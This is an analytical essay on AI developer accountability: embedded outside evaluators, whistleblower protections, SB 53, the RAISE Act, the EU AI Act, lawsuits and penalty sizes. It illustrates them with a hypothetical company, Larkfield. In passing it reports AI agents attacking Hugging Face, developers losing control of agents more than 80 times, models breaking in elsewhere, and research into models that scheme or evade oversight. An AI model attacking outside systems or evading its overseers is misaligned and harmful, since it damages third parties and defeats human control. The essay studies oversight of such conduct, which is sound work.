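Traditional outside testers receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But the timing supports the argument, since the attack happened during internal tests. After the attack, the METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

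On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer arrangements with four organisations: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI said public reports from independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk, and that assessors with inside access could find failures it hadn't anticipated. It also said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

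The terms differ a lot. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
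| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two have still to agree the scope of a second study, on monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with its transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks, from early December, judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | A report that leaves out internal-only models. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets everything |
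| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and debug training | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The agreements contain some real protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, controls the text of its report and can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

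But OpenAI keeps a lot of control over what the assessors hear. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no outsider has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

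These rules would make it hard to discover another rushed review like GPT-4o's, which became public because employees talked to a reporter. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This is true, but an employee with information that reflects badly on the company may still not want the company to arrange the meeting.

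Transluce's terms leave a different gap. If Transluce found in December that an internal model was behaving like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Mowshowitz's broader criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is largely correct, since Apollo, METR and Goodfire are studying models and Transluce is studying tests. They might find that a model deceives its users, but none of them is responsible for finding out whether the chief executive released it over the advisers' objections, or whether the reviewers saw the right version. Transluce will come closest in a follow-up planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

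### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to provide what Mowshowitz finds missing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

Anthropic had begun doing this with METR by mid-October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*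 that Anthropic can demand narrow redactions and METR can publicly object to them.

These terms are better than any of OpenAI's four assessors received, but so far Anthropic has given them only to METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR's November study of Anthropic's research came out of an earlier arrangement, so it doesn't test the new terms.

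Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators work for a regulator. The point about authority is stronger, because METR's reviews have criticised Anthropic quite sharply despite the social ties, but candour would not help if Anthropic asked the team to leave.

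### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's other main partner has a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

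The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules.

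Under the new rules, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'. Plants not under the new rules went on hiring and paying auditors as before.

Auditors under the old system missed most violations. They reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to hide violations.

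The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change helped most. That matters for AI because developers have so far made only some of these changes. METR is funded by donations and Transluce is working for OpenAI unpaid, so neither receives a fee from the developer. But Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends. An unpaid auditor can still have something valuable to lose. METR, for example, depends on the companies for access to their models and for free use of them in its research. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a search for other ways to pay auditors.

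The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in full. A technician in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the new reading with the first. A second auditor at Larkfield could recheck the version, dates and scores in L4's file in much the same way, but two honest experts might still disagree about whether L4 was safe enough to release.

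## What happens when employees report a bad review?

An auditor who finds that Larkfield tested the wrong version of L4 can't easily tell whether the manager who signed the file knew, but a tester who warned the manager that morning would know.

Researchers who study corporate fraud have the same difficulty. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using searches of about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. The companies settled before any court reached a verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, so the researchers couldn't tell from outside whether a case was deliberate fraud, gross negligence or an honest mistake.

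### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees often come across fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. Employees' true share may be higher, because they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists credited with exposing frauds.

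*Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) analysed 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds this way.

These figures apply only partly to AI. In nine out of ten of the examiners' cases, someone had stolen or misused the employer's assets, so the employer usually had good reason to welcome a tip. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are more like a falsified safety review because the company's managers may benefit from them. Neither study includes frauds that nobody discovered. Financial fraud may also leave traces with banks, customers and analysts, while almost everyone who can see an unreleased model's test results works for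 its developer. Staff are therefore probably even more important for detecting bad AI reviews, although the eleven documented AI cases, four of which insiders revealed, are too few to prove this.

Reporting fraud can damage an employee's career. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Money seems to make employees more willing to take that risk. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

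Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in Sarbanes-Oxley, a 2002 law on corporate controls, had any effect. Their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work. Even so, a ban on retaliation may not be enough to persuade many people to come forward.

### From non-disparagement terms to the 2026 dismissals

OpenAI once used contracts to keep departing staff quiet. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to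 Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks weren't yet illegal.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that people needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged. Robinson wanted it to work more like a nuclear plant or an airport, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience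 of making aircraft or reactors safe.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". The company replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

Robinson's job makes him a strong witness to how OpenAI worked, but he mainly accused the company of a general lack of care, which is harder to investigate than a missing test. He is right that rules depend on culture. A Larkfield tester who expects her manager to resent bad news may never report the wrong version, regardless of the policy. But the leaders who want to launch L4 also shape Larkfield's culture, and culture is harder to audit than a signature. A rule that sends every report to the board gives some protection even when the culture is bad.

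Around the start of the same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The three disputed this:

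- Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
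- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI dismissed the three employees, but its motive is disputed. The company had tolerated some public criticism. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled. It may have good legal reasons for this, but its silence leaves other employees unsure which conversations with METR could get them fired.

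According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter. Clear rules would help the company as well as its staff, because it could then point to the rule an employee had broken.

An earlier dismissal was also hard for outsiders to judge. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

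### What California protects

California's SB 53, as published by FindLaw, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports either a violation of the law's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a biosecurity tester at Larkfield discovers that the company released the June version of L4 on the basis of April's tests. The tester is very probably a covered employee.

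The tester can probably report a violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield's framework requires tests of the version it releases, the company has broken the law as well as its own policy. The tester needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong.

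The employee can report a bad review to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Larkfield can't lawfully use a contract, such as a non-disparagement agreement, to stop her.

She can also stay anonymous. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not share them with any officer or director accused in the report. Larkfield's directors would therefore hear about the April tests even if the chief executive did not want to mention them.

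If Larkfield dismissed her, she would first have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. Larkfield would then need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule matters most when the employer gives another explanation, as OpenAI did in October. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the dismissal would make other employees afraid to speak up.

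The state can fine a developer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a small penalty for a large developer, which has annual revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat. The law also doesn't stop a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously, which may be easy if only four people ran the biology tests.

### Who and what the law leaves out

The table applies California's rules to several people at Larkfield, based largely on the analysis by the Institute for Law & AI.

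| Who reports what | Does California law protect them? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the tester has reasonable cause |
| A salesperson tells the attorney general about the same danger | Probably not, because a salesperson is unlikely to be a covered employee |
| A salesperson tells the attorney general that a system card contains a materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes, because older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking |
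| A contractor reports that Larkfield skipped a required test | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| A safety tester gives confidential logs to an outside evaluator | SB 53 does not list evaluators among the people an employee may tell |
| A safety tester tells a newspaper | Not explicitly, even if the danger is imminent |

The lack of protection for contractors is a serious gap because developers often hire them to attack models and test safeguards. A contractor who noticed in February 2026 that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters weren't running on contractors' chats could not have counted on SB 53 for protection, even though contractors were among the people best placed to notice the problem.

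Employees also have less protection when a company breaks a commitment that appears only in a voluntary policy. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's strictest commitments are of this kind. Breaking one isn't necessarily illegal, so to be protected, the employee may have to show a catastrophic danger rather than a violation of the law. That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But if the company falsely said it had kept the commitment, the employee might be able to report the false statement as a violation.

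The dispute over Korbak shows why the gap for outside evaluators matters. Developers now invite evaluators to find problems, but an employee who tells them about one has to trust that the company won't later call the conversation a leak. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting the details of their models and their customers' data, but they could agree in advance that staff may tell an approved evaluator anything relevant to a safety commitment, and require the evaluator to keep trade secrets confidential.

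Some staff go to journalists instead. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn…*. Such a report can quickly put pressure on a company, but readers can't check which model an unnamed employee means or whether its safety review broke a rule.

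### Federal and European protection

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike California's law, it has no casualty or damage thresholds. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person, and the bill is meant to remove that doubt.

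Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Legal 500 says the bill covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues say that coverage was added in a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, introduced in June by Grassley and Senator Chris Coons. The bill does not create its own reward for whistleblowers.

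In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it also protects their relatives, which SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI considers protection for relatives useful because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. But the directive concerns breaches of EU law, so it offers less help to someone reporting that a company broke a purely voluntary promise.

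### How to tell whether a channel works

Anthropic's policy promises its board regular updates on reported breaches. OpenAI's framework doesn't, so its directors depend more on SB 53's quarterly rule.

Outsiders would need more than the number of reports to judge these channels. If Larkfield receives none in a year, its reviews may be excellent or its staff may be afraid to report problems. Larkfield could publish how long it took to answer each report, how many it confirmed and how often a report delayed a release. It could also compare the pay and promotions of people who reported problems with those of similar colleagues two years after the report, and have an outsider survey staff anonymously about whether they would use the channel. The board could test the channel by having an auditor submit a realistic report and checking how it was handled.

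The most useful figure would be the share of serious problems that staff reported internally before anyone else found them. As far as is publicly known, none of the four AI cases that insiders revealed came to light through a formal reporting channel. This is only weak evidence that the channels fail, because the public would probably never hear about an employee's report that led a company to fix a bad review before release.

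## What penalties does the law attach to broken safety commitments?

Suppose the tester at Larkfield tells California's attorney general that the company released the June version of L4 on the basis of tests run in April. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue Larkfield for up to $1 million. He only has to show that Larkfield's framework required tests of the version it released and that Larkfield didn't run them. He doesn't need to show that L4 was dangerous or hurt anyone.

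Most safety laws set the standard themselves, as a building code does. SB 53 instead has each developer write its own standard and then requires the developer to follow it. Older laws against deceptive business practices can also make a promise enforceable. If Larkfield tells customers that it monitors its models around the clock but doesn't, it may have misled them, even though no statute required the monitoring. The states that have sued OpenAI have relied mainly on such laws.

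### California's SB 53

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

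A large developer's published framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, and reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

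SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, or about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would not cover a Larkfield manager who wrote that outside biologists had tested L4 when he knew they had cancelled, though it probably would if his assistant had wrongly told him that they came.

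The exception covers only statements. If Larkfield skips a required test because it honestly misread its framework, it has still failed to comply. Its honesty may reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is. This could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where critics said OpenAI had misread its own rule and OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026).

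Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation. A customer, a competitor or a watchdog group has to persuade him to act. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether releasing L4 after skipping five tests would count as one violation or five.

Some failures of review remain legal. Larkfield's chief executive can legally overrule the reviewers if the company's framework allows it. Larkfield can also raise its threshold for biological weapons a week before L4 would cross it, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so it could release L4 before anyone outside the company learns that the rule has changed.

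### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law follows SB 53 closely, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

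New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, which had maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million and would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let a court decide whether a safety review had reached an acceptable answer. Without it, New York, like California, will mostly enforce developers' compliance with their own frameworks, and a developer with a weak framework will face less legal risk than one that breaks a strict framework.

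### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. They can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary code of practice. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but a company that breaks it loses its simplest evidence of complying with the Act.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require safeguards. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

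The same maximum applies to a company that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If Larkfield carelessly sent the AI Office the April version's test results and described them as L4's, it could owe a fine even if nobody meant to deceive. This is stricter than SB 53, which would exempt an honest and reasonable mistake about the results.

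The Act is weak on what happens before release because it mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. A research model that Larkfield uses only in its own California laboratory probably falls outside it.

### OpenAI's narrower legal framework

A side effect of SB 53 is that developers have good reason to include fewer commitments in the framework it requires, because they can be fined for breaking them. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, basing its case on the company's Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the one the law requires, so the same argument would be harder to make now.

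The texts bear out the two differences that Not For Private Gain criticises, on internal models and on halting development, and they differ in other ways too:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legally binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight |
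| Most dangerous level | Safeguards needed during development, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them | No deployment until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Choice of safeguards | Sufficient safeguards required at High and at Critical | "Appropriate" safeguards, with no minimum for each tier |
| Loss of control of a model | Not a category of its own | One of four categories, with three tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory |

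OpenAI may face legal trouble over the first row. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around its oversight. OpenAI seems to have treated the law's example as the whole requirement. Internal use could also be dangerous if an employee misused the model or a thief stole it. OpenAI covers theft in a chapter on security, but an attorney general could still argue that its framework is incomplete.

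The new framework is broader in some respects. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it commits OpenAI to consider every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. It also implies a limit on development by saying that a model "may be approved for continued development" when the remaining risk is acceptable. But an implied limit is much harder to enforce than the explicit promise to halt.

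OpenAI says the new document applies the relevant parts of its approach to specific legal duties. It also wants to be free to define catastrophic risk differently in the Preparedness Framework, which is meant to advance the science. Developers would set fewer ambitious goals if they could be fined for missing any of them.

The Preparedness Framework still has some legal force. OpenAI can abandon this voluntary promise, but if it told the public that it had followed the framework while knowing that it hadn't, the statement could break SB 53's ban on misleading claims about managing catastrophic risk.

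### The Midas Project's complaint about Astra

In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The new framework sorts each danger into three tiers, but OpenAI had published no tier for any of these models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks.

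The new framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. It says OpenAI will estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and will publish "details" of its assessments, which isn't quite a promise to publish the tiers. Readers could also work out Astra's tier for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had rated the model Critical under the Preparedness Framework and the new framework describes its top tier in very similar terms.

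The complaint is more convincing on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category, so a system card based on it leaves that assessment out. OpenAI may have done the assessment privately, but SB 53 requires OpenAI to summarise it in the public report on a new model. The omission is also hard to excuse because it came in the months after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

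The complaint remains an allegation. The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty, and the attorney general has not publicly adopted its argument. If he adopted it, and a court counted each model as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also describes two claims, one under each law. The state isn't asking for SB 53's $1 million penalties, but SB 53 may still come into the case because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another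 law.

The older laws probably fit the facts better, because an internal research model carried out most of the attack and OpenAI's legal framework barely covers such models. SB 53's incident-reporting duty may not apply either. The law treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers.

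The unfair competition claim is based largely on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the court accepts this argument, a developer's voluntary safety promises will carry a legal risk in California even if they are not in its SB 53 framework. The second claim, which doesn't depend on any promise, is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

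Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, which he opened in September. The complaint says OpenAI answered a subpoena served on the 30th with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference suggests that the public record was seriously incomplete, but not all of the incidents were attacks like the one on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they have not all been separately confirmed as cyberattacks.

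OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI company has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, which is a good argument against treating OpenAI as uniquely careless but doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately.

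The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money obtained unlawfully, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported in November.

### Other suits and inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General is seeking an injunction against practices the state considers deceptive or unfair, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. PPC Land (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, rather than reviews for catastrophic risk. It is still relevant because an injunction could force changes to a product already on the market, and no other government action described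 here names a chief executive.

The Associated Press reported that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over similar harms. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Four nonprofits seeking a broader order sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as Bonta's first claim, and the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property themselves, and they can't collect civil penalties. The case has only just begun.

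Other states are still gathering information. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records in an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The same month, 15 states jointly demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

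The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide, is also investigating OpenAI and other developers. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports at the start of October that the inquiry was likely to escalate. Later that month, CBS News reported that the commission had confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The commission has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

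Even if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did act, it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order restricting the company's conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it, as the FTC did with Facebook. For a safety review, the order might be more useful than a fine. If the order required Larkfield to test the exact version it releases, the company could no longer drop that rule by editing its framework.

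### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House accord of September 2026, which Duball describes as self-regulatory, is voluntary, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it. But if the company falsely told customers that auditors had checked its controls under the accord, a state could treat that statement as deceptive.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

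### Are the penalties large enough?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects for breaking it is greater than what it gains. If *p* is the chance that it is caught and penalised, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain, the penalty deters when:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose Larkfield would make an extra $100 million by releasing L4 a month early, without finishing its biology tests, and has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter the company, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, because even if Larkfield were certain to be caught, it could pay $1 million and keep the other $99 million.

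The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or roughly $95,000 a minute. The table shows how long, at that rate, OpenAI would take to bring in revenue equal to each maximum penalty.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's deceptive-practices law, one violation | $10,000 | 6 seconds |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by two defendants | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
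| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10½ minutes |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

Only the European fine is comparable in size to Larkfield's gain. At a 10% chance of detection, a $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $150 million, enough to make the early release unprofitable in expectation. The deterrent is weaker in practice because the Commission may impose less than the maximum. It also calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover, which can be far below current revenue for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

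The American penalties could also be larger if a court counts violations differently. The table counts each of OpenAI's 80 incidents as one violation, but a court might count each customer who received a misleading statement. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, the amount Bonta requested, so 100,000 customers would bring the maximum to $250 million for each defendant. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the company's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately.

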